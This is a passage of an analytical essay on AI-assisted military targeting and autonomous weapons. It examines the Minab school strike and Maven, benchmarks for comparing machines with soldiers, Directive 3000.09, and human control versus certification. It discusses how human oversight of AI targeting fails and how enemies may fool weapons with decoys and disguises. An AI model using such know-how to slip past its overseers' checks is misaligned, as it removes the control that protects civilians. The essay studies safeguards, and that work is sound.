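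Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. He may be right, but he also notes that CNN did not explain exactly how the analyst used AI or how anyone found the mistake. It would be a clear case of trusting a machine too much only if the chatbot invented the nuclear connection and the analyst believed it. The analyst might instead have started with a wrong idea and asked the chatbot to help write it up.

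The report then spread through a large organisation where many people could have questioned it. Having so many readers gave less protection than it seems to, because officers who all read the same report are not checking it independently. By the time planners were choosing aircraft, many of them may have taken the analyst's conclusion for an established fact. Ramos, the Ranger platoon leader, had also trusted sources that agreed with one another.

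Yet somebody found the error, and the Americans did not board the ship. Supporters of human control can fairly count this as a narrow success. The preparation needed to board a ship also helped, because it left much more time to discover the mistake than a missile strike would have.

### Did the machines weaken human judgement?

Critics think these cases show software producing targets faster than people can examine them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours, and about 13,000 within a month. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said armies use such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

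A rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, is weak evidence of how carefully people checked each one, because many teams can work at once and staff can prepare targets long before a war begins. To treat the pace as strong evidence of poor checking, investigators would need to know how many reviewers there were, how long each spent on a target and what information they had. A source has described the time per target for Lavender, but no comparable figure is public for Maven.

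Defenders of automation see human failures in the same events. People let the record of the school go out of date, missed the analyst's note and ignored warnings, and none of these errors required AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after officials relied on outdated maps and databases. The Decoder reports that AI is now supposed to close the gaps that the Minab inquiry found. According to Keating, Palantir has upgraded Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before recommending a target.

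This defence is reasonable with regard to the old record, but officials claim speed as one of the software's main benefits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a remark that AI can turn hours or days of work into seconds. If an army uses the time saved to check each target again, the software may protect civilians. If it uses the time to attack more targets, it will act on old database errors sooner and more often. Commanders make that choice, so the outcome does not depend on the software alone.

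Three cases cannot settle whether teams of people and machines do better than people alone, especially since journalists learned of them because something had gone badly wrong or nearly had. Nobody has published how often an officer rejected a bad recommendation from Maven, or how often Maven drew attention to a mistake staff would have missed. Without those numbers, critics and defenders can each cite examples of people harmed by automation or by human carelessness, and all the examples may be accurate.

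Shabibi (2026) comes closer to a comparison in *Maven's dawn*, a study of the American military's early use of AI in Somalia, written for Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm. He found that harm to civilians increased after the military introduced AI, and found no evidence that AI reduced it. The increase does not prove that AI made targeting worse, since civilian harm can also grow when an army strikes more often or in more populated places. But it counts against the assumption that adding AI to human targeting must already be saving lives.

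The cases do refute the common reassurance that a person's approval is enough to make targeting safe. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses before Congress made the same point in September. Even if an official says that a human approved every strike, that person may not have been able to discover a mistake.

These failures are weak evidence for full autonomy, though its supporters may argue that if the officer adds nothing, an army might as well remove the officer and save the time. The Lavender source describes an officer with 20 seconds, and the reviewers in the Minab case reportedly had an outdated record. Because they had almost no chance to succeed, their failures don't show how well they would have done with ten minutes and a new photograph.

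### Making the second check independent

Two changes could reduce the chance that the officer and the software are wrong about the same target. The officer could judge the target before seeing the software's recommendation, so that it cannot influence the officer's first impression. The officer and the software could also use different evidence. In Minab, someone who looked for the site on a public map or searched for its name might have found the school's website, while rereading the military record would only have shown the old description.

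An army could also reverse the usual roles by having a person propose the target and software look for reasons not to attack, such as recent photographs of children or a record that nobody had checked for years. Software suits this task because it can search a great deal of material quickly. If it can block attacks but not start them, its errors cause missed targets rather than wrongful attacks. But officers may become careless if they expect the software to stop them, so the army would have to test officers and software together.

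People also need the authority to halt strikes after a serious mistake. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. By Hudson's count, Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. When one outdated record has led to a disaster, the obvious next step is to check the same database for others, and a pause would have given officers time to do so before the next day's strikes.

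All of these measures take time, and most would make an army miss some lawful targets. A unit under fire may not have even a few minutes to spare, but the planners of an opening attack on a fixed site usually have time to check a new photograph, because the target will still be there afterwards.

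## Which benchmark should apply

Even if an army ran every trial described so far, it would need a standard to judge the results by before it could decide whether to use a weapon. The latest draft from the UN talks asks only that target selection be "adequately" predictable and reliable. Similarly, US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" but gives no figure. Defenders, critics and officials have proposed or implied at least six benchmarks that could serve as the standard.

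| Benchmark | Where it comes from | What the weapon must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average soldier as he is | Heller | Comply with IHL at least as well as the troops who would otherwise fight | Poor troops set a low bar, and armies rarely know their own error rates |
| The well-trained, conscientious soldier | Critics such as Amoroso | Match competent troops who try to obey the law | The army may have no such soldiers to send |
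| The reasonable commander | The law of war | Give the person who activates it good grounds to expect only lawful strikes | It judges the decision, so civilians can die without anyone failing the test |
| The soldier aided by the same technology | Bo's argument about teams | Do better than a person with the same sensors and software | It does not help where a person has no time or no radio link |
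| A fixed maximum error rate | Directive 3000.09, which calls for minimum thresholds | Stay below a stated figure | Nobody has agreed on the figure, or on what to count |
| An enemy who adapts | Directive 3000.09 | Keep working while skilled opponents try to fool it | Results depend on how good the opponents in the test are |

Unlike the other five, the last row describes the conditions of a test rather than a passing mark. Testers could combine it with any of the others, for example by asking whether a machine does better than average soldiers when the same people try to deceive both.

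### Real soldiers and better ones

Heller's relational test uses the average soldier as its benchmark. M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, sets a higher standard in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Cummings argues that weapons pursuing moving or unexpected targets should have to be proven "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances", both at identifying targets and at responding to unexpected events within the rules of engagement.

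A wide margin is also much easier to prove. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 5 per cent of the harmless people they meet. Testers want a 95 per cent confidence level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. If the soldiers' rate is p₁ and the machine's is p₂, each side needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

encounters. A machine with a true rate of 4 per cent would need about 6,700 encounters to show that it was better, and the soldiers would need as many. At 2 per cent, about 585 each would be enough. An army that wants to use a slightly better machine may therefore never be able to show that it is better.

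Using the average soldier as the benchmark also means that the standard falls whenever the army gets worse. Using the conscientious soldier avoids this problem and is closer to what armies say they expect of their troops. But a commander whose only available platoon has not slept cannot send a better one. If the machine would kill fewer civilians than the tired platoon, rejecting it because ideal soldiers would do even better could lead to more civilian deaths that night. The higher benchmark makes more sense for a ministry that has years to decide between buying machines and training its soldiers properly.

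### The commander, the team and the number

The law of war judges commanders by what they could reasonably have expected. When the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, it asked what a reasonably well-informed person in his position would have foreseen, making reasonable use of the available information. For an autonomous weapon, the answer depends on the test results the commander has seen. An officer who knows only how the weapon performs in benign conditions has weak grounds for trusting it against an enemy known to use decoys. The benchmark therefore gives the officer a legal reason to ask for evidence that could rank soldiers and machines, though it cannot rank them itself.

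Comparing an autonomous weapon with a soldier aided by target-recognition software has a better legal basis than comparing it with an unaided soldier. Attackers must take feasible precautions, and an army that owns such software can usually give it to a soldier. The aided soldier is therefore the best general benchmark when a person has time to make a real check. When jamming or speed prevents that check, the army has to compare the autonomous weapon with an unaided soldier, another weapon or no attack.

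The CCW already has a precedent for a fixed maximum. Its amended protocol on mines allows no more than 10 per cent of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 to still work as a mine after 120 days. Engineers can check these limits by laying mines on a test range and counting the ones that remain, but wrongful attacks are much harder to count.

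A fixed maximum error rate also ignores how often soldiers err. A limit of 1 per cent would forbid a machine that errs 2 per cent of the time from replacing soldiers who err 5 per cent of the time, but would allow one that errs 0.9 per cent of the time to replace soldiers who err 0.1 per cent of the time. The limit works better as a minimum requirement alongside a comparison with soldiers, so that a weapon cannot pass merely because the soldiers erred very often.

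### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, so the wording in force may now differ from the 2023 text. During the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* argued that the update should build human control into the weapons instead of just redefining them.

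The 2023 text requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban them. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new edition had missed a chance to clarify this language. The vagueness is deliberate, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's surroundings.

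A US Senate committee has since approved a more specific rule, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. The proposal would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Those records would help investigators, but operators would still need enough time and information to decide when to stop the weapon.

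The directive is more demanding about testing. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive's definition of failure includes failures caused by decoys, jamming and spoofing, so a manufacturer could not excuse a wrongful attack by blaming enemy countermeasures. Before the military fields a weapon, testers must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

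Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. A modified weapon needs a new review if its software, mission, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved.

These rules do not require a comparison with soldiers. The directive puts a senior research official in charge of overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but it contains none itself. It also explains that minimising failure does not mean reducing risk to the lowest possible level, which would require never attacking. That is reasonable, but it leaves officials to decide how many mistakes to accept in a mission.

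The directive's definition of an unintended engagement leaves another gap. The term covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If an officer orders a strike on a building he wrongly believes is a barracks, and the weapon hits that building, the strike is arguably not an unintended engagement. A weapon could therefore meet the directive's standard while hitting targets that were listed by mistake.

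The 2026 update worried some in Congress, including Gallego (2026), a senator and Marine combat veteran. In a letter to the defence secretary, he asked whether the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also warned that an enemy might deliberately trigger accidents in hastily fielded weapons so that host countries would restrict American bases or flights. Such restrictions would give an enemy a reason to provoke wrongful attacks, even if it gained nothing from the deaths themselves. Tests would then have to include attempts to trick weapons into attacking allies and civilians near friendly bases, as well as tricks that hide enemy tanks.

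### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The ICRC does not base its position on how well soldiers perform. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and all those that target people, and to limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, with restrictions on where and for how long the weapons operate.

A weapon can have a low error rate and still be unpredictable. In the hypothetical case of a dormant fault that struck two campaigns in 100, the machines made half as many wrongful attacks as soldiers on average, but no commander could have known beforehand which campaigns would go wrong. If a machine errs more often but at a steady rate, a commander can estimate the harm before each mission and keep the machine away from places where the harm would be too great. The ICRC is right to treat unpredictability as a separate problem, although its proposed ban would still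 require someone to decide how much predictability is enough.

The proposed ban on targeting people is harder to justify by performance alone. Machines are likely to make errors about people who surrender or are wounded, but better ones might eventually handle these cases as well as soldiers do. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds, which would remain even if machines matched soldiers. Its rule would be much easier to enforce than a limit on error rates, since inspectors could check what a weapon's target profiles describe. But it would forbid even a machine that spared more civilians than soldiers would. Campaigners give this ban high priority. Jurist reported that after the November conference in Geneva, Stop Killer Robots criticised the outcome for delaying prohibitions on weapons aimed at people.

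The Geneva draft's "adequately" could work if states interpreted it according to the danger to civilians. An error rate that is adequate over an empty sea would then be too high in a town. But as the draft stands, each state could decide for itself what was adequate, and two states could approve very different weapons while claiming to follow the same rule.

### Human control or certification beforehand

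Many states and campaigners want rules that preserve meaningful human control, whatever the error rate. In 2022, 70 states, including the United States and Britain, made a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the UN in which, Heller notes, they acknowledged disagreement about what such control requires. Even close allies word their policies differently. The Cove, an Australian Army forum, counts three formulas among Australia's coalition partners.

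Cummings describes several things "meaningful human control" could mean. A person might only have to launch the weapon, perhaps from thousands of miles away, or might also have to watch it until impact and be able to call off the attack. Cummings thinks the first hardly counts as meaningful control, and the second gives people a task they often do badly, because they must judge incomplete information under extreme time pressure.

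Cummings illustrates the problem with a disaster over northern Iraq in 1994. Two American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a nearby radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the fighters did not know this. People controlled every stage of the attack, and one investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident.

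The "meaningful human certification" that Cummings and Heller prefer has two layers:

- A senior official certifies that a target is lawful and specifies the conditions under which forces may attack it.
- The manufacturer and the armed forces certify that the weapon can identify and attack such targets with better than human odds, using international standards that do not yet exist.

Cummings argues that a Tomahawk cruise missile already passes this test against fixed, well-mapped targets such as bridges, because it is more accurate than a pilot and errs only when people enter the wrong information or choose the wrong target. In 2019, Cummings judged that weapons that use machine learning to find moving targets did not pass and would not soon. Computer vision has improved greatly since then, but a manufacturer would still have to prove that it has improved enough for a particular weapon.

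The first layer can fail without any fault in the weapon, as when American planners mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a supply warehouse. Cummings accepts that such mistakes happen but says the line of accountability is clear. The inquiry into the Minab school strike remains unpublished, which suggests that the line is less clear than Cummings says.

The second layer is vulnerable to an enemy who changes tactics after the tests. Directive 3000.09 partly addresses this, because its rule on changed countermeasures makes approval conditional on the enemy behaving roughly as reviewers expected. But officials can apply the rule only if they notice the change. Suppose an enemy introduces a new tactic every eight weeks, and the army takes three weeks to discover each one and another three to retest and repair its weapons. The certificate would then match the enemy's current tactics for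 only two weeks in every eight. Even if the army withdrew the weapon as soon as it discovered each new tactic, it would already have relied on a misleading certificate for three weeks.

Certification and control therefore solve different problems, and Heller is too quick to replace one with the other. Certification can prevent foreseeable errors before a battle, when people have time to think. Someone who can stop the weapons gives some protection against a trick the certifiers missed, if they have independent information about what the weapons are hitting.

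### When a developer sets the standard

In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, disagreed over several issues, including the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on this use. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, but left open whether later models might be. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use", according to Arms Control Today.

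Anthropic applied a minimum standard of reliability but, like the Geneva draft, did not express it as an error rate that outsiders could check. The Pentagon's answer makes the law the benchmark. Unreliable models could fail that test too, because a commander who uses a weapon without good reason to trust it may breach the duty to take precautions. The two sides also disagreed about who should decide whether a model was good enough.

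Developers and armed forces each have a sensible case for deciding whether a model is good enough to use in a weapon. The developer knows more about how its model fails, and it should not have to sell the model for a dangerous job it believes the model is unfit to do. But the armed forces know more about the targets, the surroundings and the other safeguards, and voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for this reason that the military should own the software that coordinates its autonomous weapons.

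The June memorandum strengthened the government's position. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), agencies must ensure that nobody can disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on without prior approval. This protects troops from losing a system mid-battle. It could also delay a developer who finds a dangerous fault and wants to switch the model off immediately, so the military would need a fast way to approve such requests. Congress has not legislated on the reliability of the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The question has therefore been left largely to contracts and the Pentagon's own rules.

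### Missile defence at sea

The choice of benchmark makes little difference for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles far from civilian traffic. Neither average nor excellent sailors could do the gun's job by hand because, as Cummings notes, even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react. An aided sailor can only supervise the gun, and its commander has good grounds to expect lawful strikes. An enemy might use decoys to waste the ship's ammunition, but would find it hard to make the gun kill civilians because none are nearby.

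Directive 3000.09 reflects this agreement. It exempts supervised weapons from senior review if they defend crewed ships or bases by targeting objects in attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

The agreement weakens when other aircraft are nearby. In 2003, the Patriot shot down about one allied aircraft per 20,000 flights, which would have met a limit of one per 10,000 but not one per 100,000. Commanders in crowded airspace therefore need a stricter limit than those in the open ocean, along with reliable information about which aircraft are friendly or civilian.

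### Tanks in open country

The choice of benchmark matters most for weapons that attack armoured vehicles in open country. Tanks are fairly easy to recognise, but farmers may be driving through the same area. The following invented rates are the number of civilian vehicles wrongly attacked out of every 1,000.

| | Ordinary conditions | Enemy disguises civilian vehicles as armour |
|---|---|---|
| Average soldiers | 50 | 100 |
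| Well-trained, rested soldiers | 20 | 50 |
| Average soldiers using the software | 12 | 40 |
| Machine alone | 15 | 120 |

In ordinary conditions, the machine does better than both average and well-trained soldiers, but it does worse than average soldiers who have the software and would fail a fixed limit of 10 per 1,000. Against an enemy who uses disguises, it does worse than everyone. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the machine outperforms well-trained soldiers, and a critic could use the same data to show that it is the most dangerous option in the table.

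If the aided soldiers operate drones by radio, jamming can rule them out as an option. The army then has to compare the machine with artillery, a riskier mission by soldiers, and letting the tanks go. The machine might be the best of these in ordinary conditions, but letting the tanks go may be better if the enemy is using disguises.

Just Security describes a case in which the weapon's legal category is also uncertain. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. Directive 3000.09 treats "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a target group an operator can select, so drones that attack only that formation are semi-autonomous and need no senior review. A model of tank is too general to count as such a group. If the drones start searching the area for individual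 tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected.

The software may recognise tanks equally well before and after they scatter, so a benchmark based only on recognition would show no difference. But the commander approved an attack on a formation in the open, and scattered tanks may hide beside barns and houses. The reasonable commander is the more useful benchmark here. He would have poor grounds for letting the drones continue the search unless he had considered in advance what they might do if the tanks scattered.

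### Infantry fighting in a city

Most of the benchmarks currently rule out using a machine to hunt enemy fighters in an inhabited city. Heller thinks machines may be decades from matching soldiers there, if they ever do. Fighters and civilians would share the same streets and sometimes wear the same clothes, so a commander could hardly be satisfied beforehand that every strike would be lawful. The enemy could also make some of the many civilians nearby look like targets. The ICRC would prohibit the weapon simply because it targets people.

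The average soldier is the benchmark most likely to give a different answer from the others. If exhausted infantry did as badly as the anxious police officers who shot at surrendering suspects, a cautious machine that fired only at people who had already fired could plausibly do better, at least until an enemy learned to fake or provoke gunfire. It might still do worse than rested troops, or than troops with the same sensors and a small robot to send around the corner first. Anyone who wants to use machines in cities therefore has to explain why the army should settle for doing better than its most exhausted soldiers when it could rest them or equip them better.

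### Who has to prove it

Because nobody has reliable error rates for soldiers, the burden of proof often decides the outcome. Without that data, the weapon stays out of use if the state must show that it is safer, but the army can use it if critics must show that it is more dangerous. Heller puts the burden on the state. Cummings puts it on manufacturers and the armed forces together, and would end American manufacturers' legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents. This allocation makes sense because the people who build and buy the weapons control most of the evidence, and civilians near the fighting cannot run trials.

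CSIS gives the best argument against waiting too long for proof. "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," it warns, because Russia is gaining experience with autonomous drones in Ukraine. CSIS also says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, though Russia's V2U comes closest. It recommends that American forces experiment during training and exercises. That would help the state meet its burden of proof, because it can measure error rates in exercises without endangering civilians in a war zone.

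The amount of evidence required should depend on how much harm a failure could cause. Directive 3000.09 already requires tests to meet a standard that fits the potential consequences of an unintended attack. Approving a supervised gun for use in an empty ocean should take less evidence than approving thousands of identical drones that search a province on their own. Because the drones could all share a fault, the army would also need evidence that it could detect the fault and stop them all in time.

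It also matters who judges the evidence. The three officials who approve American autonomous weapons all work in the Pentagon, and the deputy defence secretary can waive their review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has added some oversight. Its defence act for fiscal year 2026 includes a section on notifying it of such waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, and an earlier act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. But legislators learn little from a report that a weapon has passed review unless they also know which benchmark the reviewers used. Independent testers with security clearances could examine the secret data and publish at least the benchmark and whether anyone had tried to deceive the weapon.

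A country under invasion cannot wait for 6,700 test encounters before it defends itself. It could reasonably accept weaker evidence for a weapon that searches for tanks in evacuated fields than for one that searches for them in its own inhabited towns, because a mistake in an evacuated field is unlikely to kill a civilian.
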